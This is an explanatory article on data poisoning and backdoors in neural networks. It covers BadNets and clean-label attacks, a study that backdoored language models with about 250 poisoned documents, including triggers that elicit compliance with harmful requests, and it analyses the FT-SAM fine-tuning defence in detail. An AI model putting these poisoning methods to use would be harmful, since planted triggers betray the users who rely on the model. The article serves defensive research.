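# Sharpness-aware minimisation against backdoors and data poisoning, and its effect on neuron weight norms

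## What are a backdoor, a weight norm and sharpness-aware minimisation?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern an attacker chose. The network behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers often plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means corrupting some of a model's training data to change what the model learns.

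Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to make models more accurate on data they had not seen in training. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) turned it into a defence called FT-SAM. They trained backdoored image classifiers a little further on a few clean images, using a variant of SAM, and reported that the backdoors mostly stopped working. Their explanation is that neurons that respond to the trigger often have large weights, which SAM shrinks, but the method could work even if this explanation is wrong.

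### How poisoning plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. An attacker could pick 5,000 of them, paint a white square in the corner of each, and change their labels to "airplane". If someone else then trains a classifier on the whole set, it learns what dogs and ships look like from the untouched photographs, but it also learns that photographs with a white square are always labelled "airplane". The attacker can then add the square to a photograph of a dog, and the classifier will label it "airplane".

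The poisoning ratio is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, here 10%.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the attack in roughly this form in *BadNets*. They first used handwritten digits, with a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not get the attacker's label. They then poisoned a traffic-sign detector with triggers about the size of a Post-it note, and it labelled more than 90% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

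These attacks change labels, so a person who looks at the poisoned images can see that the labels are wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that finding some of these images takes little effort. They hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean ones, and used it to rank the full set by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 images with the worst fit included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled.

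A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Just adding the square to real airplanes does not work well, because the model can learn to recognise them without using the square. When Turner and colleagues tried this, only one class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. They then distorted the airplanes slightly before adding the trigger. The distortion was too small for a person to dispute the label, but it made the airplanes hard for a network to classify, so the trigger became the easiest feature to learn.

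Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse at everything. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies it as an "availability" attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The simplest version flips labels at random and uses no trigger. It may need a large share of the data, and it is usually easy to notice because it lowers ordinary accuracy, which a backdoor leaves nearly unchanged.

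Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor a language model, even when they make up a much smaller share of its training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, so that the models produced gibberish when given the trigger and wrote normally without it. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens (the word fragments that such models process) and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a more than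 twentyfold drop.

Producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part, cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful backdoors. Souly and colleagues provide some evidence on more harmful backdoors. They also fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Experiments on image classifiers still mostly fix the share of poisoned examples, and Zhu and colleagues' analysis of fine-tuning uses 10%. Such a figure describes the experiment's set-up and does not measure how hard the attack would be to carry out elsewhere.

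### Two defenders, and how to score them

Zhu and colleagues group defences by what the defender has. A post-training defender has a finished model that may contain a backdoor, a small number of clean examples, and no access to the full training set. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository is in this position. In the paper's main experiments, the clean examples are 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. A training-stage defender has the poisoned dataset and must train a model on it without the model learning the backdoor, usually without knowing which examples are poisoned.

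The difference matters for SAM because SAM lowers whatever loss it is given (the loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are). The post-training defender computes the loss only on clean images. These contain no trigger, so a model can fit them perfectly and still keep its backdoor. The training-stage defender's loss includes the poisoned images, so learning the trigger helps reduce it. A result for one defender therefore doesn't establish the same result for the other.

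Two percentages describe how a defence has done. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the attacker's target. Turner and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}} \,\right],$$

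where $f$ is the model, $T$ adds the trigger to an input $x$, and $y$ is the true label. The condition after the bar keeps real airplanes out of the count. Without it, a perfect model with no backdoor at all would score 10% on ten equally common classes, just for calling airplanes airplanes.

One of Zhu and colleagues' backdoored CIFAR-10 models has an ACC of 93.44% and an ASR of 97.71%. A good defence brings ASR close to zero without changing ACC. Either number can mislead alone. In the same study, a rival defence called ABL cut the ASR of one attack from 97.87% to 0.00%, but it also cut ACC from 84.49% to 48.06%. A low ASR also does not mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly, because an attack counts as failed if the model labels a triggered dog as a frog when the attacker's target is some other class.

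### The weight norm of a neuron

A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. A convolutional layer instead slides a small grid of weights, a filter, across the image. All the positions in one output channel share the same filter, so work on backdoors usually treats the whole channel as one neuron. The weight norm of a neuron is the length (L2 norm) of the vector of its incoming weights: square them, add the squares, take the root. A 2×2 filter with the weights 1, 2, −2 and 4 has the norm

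$$\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + (-2)^2 + 4^2} = \sqrt{25} = 5.$$

Real filters are bigger, but the calculation is the same. In Gu and colleagues' digit classifier, each filter in the second convolutional layer has a 5×5 grid of weights for each of 16 input channels, or 400 weights in total.

It is tempting to read a large norm as a strong neuron. The trouble is that the norm can change while the network's function does not. Consider a single neuron whose output goes through a ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero) and then through one outgoing weight $a$:

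$$f(x) = a \cdot \mathrm{relu}(w x).$$

With $w = 2$ and $a = 3$, the output is $6x$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise. With $w = 20$ and $a = 0.3$, the incoming weight is ten times as large, but the output is the same for every $x$. More generally, multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by that number leaves the network's output unchanged.

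Many image classifiers have a second source of this freedom. Batch normalisation is a layer that takes each channel's outputs over a batch of images, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If a filter feeds directly into such a layer, multiplying the filter by ten also multiplies the mean and standard deviation of its outputs by ten, so the normalisation cancels the change (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that guards against dividing by zero). The learned scale therefore sets the size of the signal leaving the layer, regardless of the filter's norm.

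*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the rescalings that leave a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, unchanged. The effect of rescaling depends on the layer. In the "pre-activation" ResNets that Zhu and colleagues use, each block contains two convolutions. The first feeds straight into batch normalisation. The network adds the second's output to a shortcut copy of the block's input, so batch normalisation does not immediately cancel a change in a single filter's scale. A filter's norm therefore does not mean quite the same thing in both layers.

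None of this makes norms irrelevant. Training moves the weights themselves, and *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, a work of 2017, points out that gradient descent treats rescaled copies of a network differently.<br>

*Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) implies that if both copies of the toy neuron make the same small error on the same input, one gradient step changes the product $aw$ about thirty times as much in the copy with $w = 20$ as in the copy with $w = 2$. The change is proportional to $a^2 + w^2$, which is about 400 in the first copy and 13 in the second. Two networks that behave identically can therefore behave differently after one more round of training.

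The scale of a neuron's weights also matters when no later operation cancels it, as an experiment in *BadNets* shows. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign detector that became active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the incoming weights of these neurons by a factor $k$, which also multiplies their weight norms by $k$. Then they retrained the later layers from scratch on clean Swedish traffic signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The resulting model classified 61.6% of triggered signs correctly with $k = 1$, 45.1% with $k = 20$ and 30.8% with $k = 100$. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the scaled neurons were somewhat active on clean images too.

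Here larger norms did make a backdoor stronger, but the attackers inflated the norms by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary poisoning produces large norms by itself. Testing that requires a separate way to identify the backdoor neurons, such as trigger-activated change (TAC), which measures how much a neuron's activation shifts when the trigger is added.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

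Ordinary training looks for weights at which the loss is low. Foret and colleagues wanted weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. Their objective is

$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon) \; + \; \lambda \|w\|_2^2 .$$

The inner part of sharpness-aware minimisation searches within a distance $\rho$ (rho, the perturbation radius) of the current weights $w$ for the point with the highest loss. The outer part adjusts $w$ to reduce that worst-case loss. Sharpness is the worst-case loss minus the loss at $w$, or $\max L(w+\epsilon) - L(w)$. It measures how much the loss can rise when the weights move by at most $\rho$.

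The last term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training methods share. It shrinks weight norms directly, regardless of sharpness. Showing that SAM itself reduces norms therefore requires comparing it with ordinary training under the same weight decay.

Finding the true worst point nearby would be far too slow, so SAM approximates it. Over a short distance the loss is close to a straight slope, $L(w+\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \epsilon \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. On a slope the highest point within reach lies straight uphill, at

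$$\hat\epsilon = \rho \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Each step of SAM computes the gradient at $w$, moves uphill by $\hat\epsilon$, and computes a second gradient at $w + \hat\epsilon$. It then returns to $w$ and takes an ordinary descent step with the second gradient. Strictly, the gradient also has second-order terms, because $\hat\epsilon$ depends on $w$. Foret and colleagues drop these terms for speed, and in a first experiment they were surprised to find that keeping them made the results worse.

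A small example shows what the second gradient does. Let the loss be

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10\,w_1^2 + w_2^2\right),$$

a valley that is steep in the $w_1$ direction and gentle in the $w_2$ direction. Start at $(1, 1)$, where the loss is 5.5, with $\rho = 0.1$, a step size of 0.05 and no weight decay. The gradient there is $(10, 1)$ and its length is about 10.05. Ordinary descent subtracts 0.05 times the gradient and arrives at $(0.50, 0.95)$.

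SAM first steps uphill by $0.1 \times (10, 1)/10.05 \approx (0.0995, 0.00995)$. At the new point, about $(1.0995, 1.00995)$, the loss is roughly 6.55 and the gradient is about $(10.995, 1.010)$. SAM then subtracts 0.05 times this gradient from the original point $(1, 1)$, which gives about $(0.45, 0.95)$.

SAM moved about 10% further than ordinary descent in the steep direction and only 1% further in the gentle one, because the extra push in each direction grows with the curvature there. This valley has a single lowest point, so both methods end up in the same area. A neural network's loss has many low points, some narrow and some wide, and the extra push is meant to make it harder for training to settle in a narrow one.

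The price is a second gradient computation at every step, which roughly doubles the cost. Foret and colleagues allowed for this by giving the ordinary runs up to twice as many passes over the data. SAM still came out ahead. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, a standard network's test error fell from 18.8% to 16.5%. A radius of 0.05 worked well as a default. (Zhu and colleagues use an adaptive form of SAM, in which larger weights may move further, and its radius is on another scale.)

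SAM was also about as robust to randomly mislabelled training data as methods built for that purpose. This robustness does not obviously extend to backdoors, because random wrong labels follow no pattern, whereas every wrong label in a poisoned dataset comes with a trigger that predicts it.

Foret and colleagues proposed SAM to improve generalisation, meaning performance on new data, but researchers still dispute whether flatness causes it. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that rescaling the weights of a simple ReLU network can make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing any prediction. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that even sharpness measures designed to ignore rescaling correlate only weakly with generalisation across modern networks, and that in several cases the sharper models did better on unfamiliar data.

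The toy neuron illustrates the first objection. Both copies fit the single data point $x = 1$, $y = 6$ perfectly, but with half the squared error as the loss, the steepest curvature is 13 around the copy with $w = 2$ and about 400 around the copy with $w = 20$. Backdoors raise a further difficulty. Generalisation in these studies means accuracy on inputs without a trigger, which a backdoored model already has, so even a settled link between flatness and generalisation would not explain why SAM should remove a backdoor.

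## How does fine-tuning with SAM remove a backdoor, and how well?

The simplest way to use a few clean images against a backdoor is to train the model further on them. This often fails, and Zhu and colleagues set out to explain why. They fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier on 2,500 clean images for 100 epochs (full passes over the images). The backdoor came from the Blended attack, whose trigger is a faint picture of Hello Kitty spread over the whole photograph. ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and ACC fell from 93.44% to 92.48%.

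### Why ordinary fine-tuning often fails

Zhu and colleagues hypothesise that the model already fits the clean images. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, which is close to zero when a model fits its data well, so the weights barely change and the backdoor remains.

Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the weight norms in the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons. The first version of their paper also reports the gradients on the first batch of 256 images, which were small for every neuron and no larger for neurons with high trigger-activated change (TAC) than for the others. So ordinary fine-tuning changes these neurons only slightly, including the ones that respond to the trigger.

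Their results on two clean-label attacks fit the hypothesis, although they don't discuss them this way. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, 10% of the total, so a clean-label attack that poisons 10% of the data puts the trigger on every airplane and leaves the model no clean ones to train on. The two models attacked this way had an ACC of only about 84.5%, so they could still learn from the clean images. Fine-tuning cut ASR to 10.76% for CLA and 5.74% for SIG. When the same attacks poisoned 5% of the data, half of the airplanes stayed clean and ACC was above 93%. Fine-tuning then left ASR at 96.29% for CLA and 92.41% for SIG.

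The hypothesis can't be the full explanation, though. The model with the white-square backdoor from *BadNets* had a normal ACC of 91.82%, and ordinary fine-tuning still cut the backdoor's ASR from 93.79% to 1.70%. A good fit to the clean images may explain why the weights move so little, but not why a small movement breaks some backdoors and not others.

### Adaptive SAM, step by step

FT-SAM uses the same clean images but changes how the model trains on them. Its objective is

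$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon), \qquad T_w = \mathrm{diag}(|w_1|, |w_2|, \ldots, |w_d|),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the clean images and $d$ is the number of weights. The only difference from plain SAM, apart from the weight-decay term, is the matrix $T_w$, which has the absolute values of the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Written out, the constraint is

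$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\epsilon_1}{w_1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\epsilon_2}{w_2}\right)^2 + \cdots + \left(\frac{\epsilon_d}{w_d}\right)^2} \le \rho .$$

It limits how far each weight moves relative to its own size. Moving a weight of 2 by 0.2 counts as much toward the limit as moving a weight of 0.2 by 0.02.

To find the worst perturbation, define $\tilde\epsilon = T_w^{-1}\epsilon$, so that $\epsilon = T_w\tilde\epsilon$. In terms of $\tilde\epsilon$ the constraint is an ordinary ball, $\|\tilde\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho$, just as in plain SAM. Treating the loss as a straight slope with gradient $g$ gives

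$$L(w + T_w\tilde\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \tilde\epsilon \cdot (T_w g).$$

The highest point in the ball lies in the direction of $T_w g$, at $\tilde\epsilon = \rho\, T_w g / \|T_w g\|_2$. Multiplying by $T_w$ to get back to the original weights gives

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T_w^2\, g}{\|T_w g\|_2}.$$

Each weight's size now enters squared. Take two weights $w = (2,\ 0.2)$ with equal gradients $g = (1, 1)$ and a radius of $\rho = 0.1$. Then $T_w g = (2,\ 0.2)$, which has length about 2.01, and $T_w^2 g = (4,\ 0.04)$. The perturbation is

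$$\epsilon \approx 0.1 \times \frac{(4,\ 0.04)}{2.01} \approx (0.199,\ 0.002).$$

The larger weight is ten times the smaller one but moves a hundred times as far. Plain SAM with the same radius would move each by about 0.071.

This is why Zhu and colleagues chose the adaptive form. In their backdoored models, neurons with high TAC tended to have large weight norms, so perturbing large weights more should disturb the backdoor more. However, the rule acts on individual weights, so a neuron with a large norm is perturbed more only because its weights tend to be larger.

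The division by $\|T_w g\|_2$ matters as much as the weighting, because it keeps the perturbation at full size when the gradient is tiny. For example, a single weight $w$ with the loss $5(w-1)^2$ has the gradient $10(w-1)$. At $w = 1.001$, the weight is almost at the minimum and the gradient is 0.01, so ordinary fine-tuning would hardly move it. Adaptive SAM with $\rho = 0.1$ first pushes the weight up by 10%, to about 1.101, where the gradient is about 1.01. The resulting update is about a hundred times as large as in ordinary fine-tuning. In this one-weight example, the weight would just bounce around the minimum, but a network has many directions in which it can drift.

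Zhu and colleagues measured the same effect in the backdoored network. On the first batch, the gradients under FT-SAM were much larger than under ordinary fine-tuning, and they were largest for neurons with high TAC.

Because SAM undoes the perturbation before it takes its step, a neuron that it perturbs strongly need not end up with smaller weights.

### What the adaptive rule was for

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, invented the rule for a different purpose, which was to measure sharpness in a way that stays the same when someone rescales a network without changing its output. For example, the neuron $a \cdot \mathrm{relu}(wx)$ outputs 6 for $x = 1$ both with $w = 2,\ a = 3$ and with $w = 20,\ a = 0.3$. Adding 0.1 to each weight changes the output to 6.51 in the first case and 8.04 in the second, but raising each weight by 10% changes it to 7.26 in both. Kwon and colleagues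 proved that with a suitable $T_w$, such as the one above, sharpness is identical for any two networks that differ only by this kind of rescaling.

This is slightly at odds with the reason for using the rule against backdoors. If a neuron's weights are large only because of such a rescaling, the larger perturbation compensates for their scale, and the network's output changes no more than it would for a neuron with small weights. The rule meaningfully targets neurons with large weights only where a larger norm also means a larger effect on the output, and whether it does varies by layer.

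Kwon and colleagues also tried scaling the perturbation by the norm of the whole filter instead of by each weight, which would more directly match the idea of targeting neurons. The two versions gave similar accuracy in their tests, with the per-weight version slightly ahead. Zhu and colleagues use the per-weight version.

### The algorithm and its settings

Each FT-SAM step is a SAM step on a batch of 256 clean images, but with the perturbation derived above. $T_w$ is recomputed from the current weights at every step. The learning rate is 0.01.

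Zhu and colleagues fine-tune for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. With 2,500 images, an epoch takes about ten steps, so the full run is roughly 1,000 steps. Most of the effect comes early. Against the Blended attack, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 28.26% after one epoch and 5.0% after seven.

For PreAct-ResNet18, their main network, they set the radius $\rho$ to 2 on CIFAR-10 and to 8 on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). For VGG19-BN, a second type of network, they used 6 on all three datasets. These radii are large even for the adaptive form, since Kwon and colleagues had used 0.5 to train CIFAR-10 models from scratch. All the weights share the radius as a single budget. Spread evenly over the roughly 11 million weights of PreAct-ResNet18, a radius of 2 would move each weight by about 0.06% of its size, rather than tripling it.

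Zhu and colleagues tried radii from 1 to 8 against four attacks and concluded that the results aren't very sensitive to the choice. Small radii sometimes left part of the backdoor in place, especially with Blended and with LF, an attack whose trigger is a smooth low-frequency pattern. Large radii can reduce accuracy when clean images are few. Measuring ASR requires the trigger, so in practice the defender can check only clean accuracy, which doesn't show whether the radius is too small.

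The public code in BackdoorBench, *defense.ft sam*, also lets users set the radius, its upper and lower limits and the label smoothing (a way of softening the training labels), and turn the adaptive rule on or off. Two results reported as FT-SAM can therefore come from rather different procedures.

### The main results

Zhu and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the training data. Two use the white square from *BadNets*, one with a single target class and one that shifts every label to the next class. The others include Blended, LF, the two clean-label attacks, Input-aware and SSBA (which make a different trigger for each image), and WaNet (which slightly warps the image). On Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB they left out the clean-label attacks, because no single class holds 10% of the data.

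The table gives the average ACC and ASR in per cent, in that order. The defender has 5% clean data throughout.

| Dataset and network | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 91.24 / 95.71 | 91.83 / 38.81 | 92.10 / 2.47 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19-BN | 87.90 / 87.42 | 89.60 / 16.35 | 89.22 / 2.83 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 56.35 / 89.64 | 55.75 / 41.76 | 52.18 / 1.16 |
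| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19-BN | 50.98 / 81.65 | 51.64 / 52.19 | 50.68 / 1.49 |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | 97.35 / 97.71 | 98.09 / 62.43 | 97.02 / 0.57 |
| GTSRB, VGG19-BN | 97.01 / 83.63 | 96.96 / 45.95 | 96.78 / 0.48 |

FT-SAM brings the average ASR below 3% in every row. The averages for ordinary fine-tuning combine very different results. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, it cut ASR below 2% for both white-square attacks and for WaNet, but left it above 80% for Blended, LF and SSBA. FT-SAM's highest ASR among the ten attacks was 4.91%, against Blended. Its advantage comes mostly from also working on the backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning leaves almost intact.

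Across eight of the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM lowers average accuracy slightly, from 92.92% to 92.39%. The average over all ten rises from 91.24% to 92.10% because the other two models, which were attacked with clean-label methods, learned to recognise clean airplanes during fine-tuning.

FT-SAM lowered accuracy more on Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18, by more than four points. Ordinary fine-tuning was the better choice for three of the eight attacks. It cut ASR below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than one point, while FT-SAM lowered it by three to five. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether ordinary fine-tuning will be enough.

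The averages for VGG19-BN also include LF, an attack that failed even without a defence. Its ASR was 13.83% on CIFAR-10, 7.73% on Tiny ImageNet and 0.42% on GTSRB, so a defence had little or nothing to remove.

### Comparison with other defences

Zhu and colleagues also tested seven other defences. On CIFAR-10, i-BAU came closest to SAM fine-tuning. It searches for small input changes that each fool the model on many images, then trains the model to resist them. It lowered average ASR to 5.73%, but ACC fell to 88.19%. On Tiny ImageNet it left ASR at 60.54%. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the model, lowered ASR to 21.72% on CIFAR-10.

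To rank the defences, Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which combines the two scores:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\text{ACC}) + 1}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ASR and $\Delta$ACC are the drops in each score after the defence, written as fractions. FT-SAM took the Blended model's ASR from 97.71% to 4.91%, a drop of 0.928, and its ACC from 93.44% to 92.44%, a drop of 0.010. Its rating is therefore

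$$\frac{0.928 - 0.010 + 1}{2} = 0.959,$$

or 95.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning gets 57.26% on the same model.

A defence that does nothing scores 50% on this rating, so 57.26% is close to no defence. The highest possible rating depends on the attack's ASR before any defence. For one of the white-square attacks this was 74.42%, so even a perfect defence would score only 87.21% against it. The rating also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, so ABL still scored 80.72% when it stopped the SIG attack but lost 36 points of clean accuracy.

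With PreAct-ResNet18, FT-SAM has the highest average DER on both datasets, at 96.62% on CIFAR-10 and 92.16% on Tiny ImageNet. It has the highest DER for six of the ten attacks on CIFAR-10 but only two of the eight on Tiny ImageNet. It leads on average because it is more consistent than the other defences, each of which usually beats it on a few attacks but fails on some of the rest.

The comparison may understate how well some of the rival methods work. ABL and another method, AC, are training-stage defences, so they solve a different problem. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19-BN, ABL ended with an ACC of exactly 10.00% in six of the ten tests, which is chance level for ten classes. That looks more like failed training than a fair measure of the method.

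Zhu and colleagues took most of the settings for rival methods from an earlier edition of *BackdoorBench*, the public benchmark that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe. Three of the five people behind FT-SAM also worked on the benchmark. However, Zhu and colleagues changed the threshold for ANP, which switches off neurons that are unusually sensitive to perturbation, after finding that the recommended value failed to remove backdoors.

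FT-SAM can also replace the fine-tuning step inside other defences. After ANP pruned suspect neurons in the Blended model, ordinary fine-tuning left ASR at 42.28%, while FT-SAM left it at 2.57%. Pruning first does not always help, though Zhu and colleagues present such combinations as a strength. In the CLA model, fine-pruning followed by FT-SAM left ASR at 33.76%, while FT-SAM alone reduced it to 3.52%.

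### Less clean data and fewer poisoned images

With only 1% of the clean data, or 500 CIFAR-10 images, FT-SAM still kept the attack success rate under 5% for all ten attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images left an average attack success rate of about 48%. FT-SAM's average accuracy was about 90.4% with 500 images, compared with 92.1% with 2,500.

The results for ordinary fine-tuning also suggest how noisy such experiments can be. Against an attack called Trojan, ordinary fine-tuning left ASR at 99.70% with 1% clean data, 35.50% with 5% and 99.61% with 10%. There is no obvious reason why doubling the clean data should bring a backdoor back. The tables give one number per test, with no spread over repeated runs, so small differences between methods probably mean little. However, the gap between FT-SAM and ordinary fine-tuning on the harder attacks is too large and consistent to be noise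 of this kind.

The method also worked when the attacker poisoned fewer images. Zhu and colleagues report that FT-SAM cut the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 92.63% to 3.91% at a poisoning ratio of 5%, and from 75.59% to 3.21% at 1%. Some individual results were somewhat worse than in the main experiment, with ASRs of 8.27% for Blended at the 5% ratio and 8.23% for Trojan at 1%.

### Mistakes in the published tables

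Some of the paper's tables contain copying errors, which appear in the first version and survive in the conference version. Three tables list the wrong scores for some of the undefended models: the one that varies the amount of clean data, the one that combines FT-SAM with pruning, and the one that penalises large weights directly. From SIG onwards, or from SSBA in the table on penalising weights, each attack carries the scores that belong to the attack before it in the main CIFAR-10 table. (SIG itself carries a pair of scores that the main table does not contain.)

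The scores after the defence are unaffected, but the DER values are wrong because DER depends on the starting scores. For the same FT-SAM result against SIG, the main table gives a DER of 98.53% and the table on clean data gives 96.80%. The main table's starting scores are the ones to use.

In another error, the column for ordinary fine-tuning at a poisoning ratio of 1% exactly repeats the 5% column for all ten attacks. This produces odd results, such as fine-tuning seeming to raise the Blended backdoor's ASR from 73.88% to 83.63%. The paper therefore has no usable figure for ordinary fine-tuning at 1%, and FT-SAM's advantage at that ratio is unknown. The comparison at 5% is unaffected, with an average ASR of 64.24% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.91% after FT-SAM.

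A smaller error affects the last row of the results table above. For the Input-aware attack on GTSRB with VGG19-BN, the entry for ordinary fine-tuning repeats the CIFAR-10 entry (91.34% ACC and 19.54% ASR). Correcting it could change ordinary fine-tuning's average ASR in that row, 45.95%, by at most about ten points in either direction, leaving it far above FT-SAM's 0.48%.

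## Do backdoor neurons have larger weights?

Adaptive SAM moves large weights the furthest, so it is best suited to defending against backdoors if the neurons behind them have large weights. Zhu and colleagues claim that neurons that respond more strongly to the trigger tend to have larger weight norms. They also suggest that a neuron with a large norm can send such a strong signal that the trigger's features override the ordinary ones, but they present this as an intuition and do not test it separately.

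They thought an earlier paper by Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, implied the same link. That paper introduced a measure of how strongly a neuron responds to a trigger, and a way to estimate that response from the weights alone.

### Trigger-activated change

The measure is trigger-activated change (TAC). For neuron $k$ in layer $l$ it is

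$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(T(x)) \right\|_2 ,$$

where $D$ is a set of clean test images, $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the neuron's output for image $x$, and $T$ adds the trigger. A convolutional channel outputs a grid of numbers, so the formula subtracts one grid from the other and takes the length of the result. If the output is a single number, this is just the size of the difference.

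Suppose an image has two pixels and the trigger changes the second pixel from 0 to 1. Neuron A has the weights $(2,\ 0.1)$ and neuron B has $(0.3,\ 1.5)$. The clean images are $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$. Adding the trigger moves A's output from 2 to 2.1 on the first image and from 6 to 6.1 on the second, so A has a TAC of 0.1. B's output goes from 0.3 to 1.8 and from 0.9 to 2.4, so B has a TAC of 1.5. B responds more strongly to the trigger, although A has the larger norm (2.00 against 1.53).

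Calculating TAC requires the trigger, so researchers can use it to study backdoors but a defender normally can't. TAC also measures only how a neuron responds, not whether the response affects the prediction. If neuron B's output had no effect on the later layers, its TAC would still be 1.5. To find out whether a neuron contributes to the backdoor, researchers have to remove it and see whether ASR falls.

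### A bound calculated from the weights

Zheng and colleagues reasoned that a small trigger can flip a prediction only if some neurons are very sensitive to small changes in the image. The standard measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. If a neuron has a Lipschitz constant of 30, then moving the image by a distance of 0.1 changes the neuron's output by at most 3.

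The exact constant is hard to compute for a deep network, but an upper bound is easy. Each layer can stretch a change in its input by at most its spectral norm $\sigma$, and ReLU never stretches anything. Multiplying these limits together gives

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \|w_k^{(l)}\|_2 \,\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\!\left(W^{(i)}\right),$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the neuron's own incoming weights and $W^{(i)}$ holds all the weights of layer $i$. If two earlier layers can stretch a change by factors of 2 and 3, and the neuron's own weights have a norm of 5, the bound is 30. All the neurons in a layer share the same earlier layers, so only their own weights affect how they rank against each other.

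For a fully connected neuron, then, ranking by this bound is the same as ranking by weight norm. For a convolutional filter there are two differences. First, Zheng and colleagues arrange the filter's weights in a matrix, with one row per input channel, and take the spectral norm of that matrix. The filters

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

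both have an L2 norm of 5, but their spectral norms are 5 and 4. (This is itself an approximation, since the exact spectral norm of a convolution is expensive to compute.)

Second, they treat a convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one layer. Say a filter has an L2 norm of 5, and batch normalisation divides its output by 10 and then multiplies it by 2. The combined norm is 1. Making the filter ten times larger raises its own norm to 50, but batch normalisation then divides by 100 instead of 10, so the combined norm stays at 1.

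Their defence, channel-Lipschitzness pruning, needs no images. It removes every neuron whose value lies more than $u$ standard deviations above the average for its layer. They set $u$ to 3 on CIFAR-10, so in a layer with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the method removes the neurons above 1.6.

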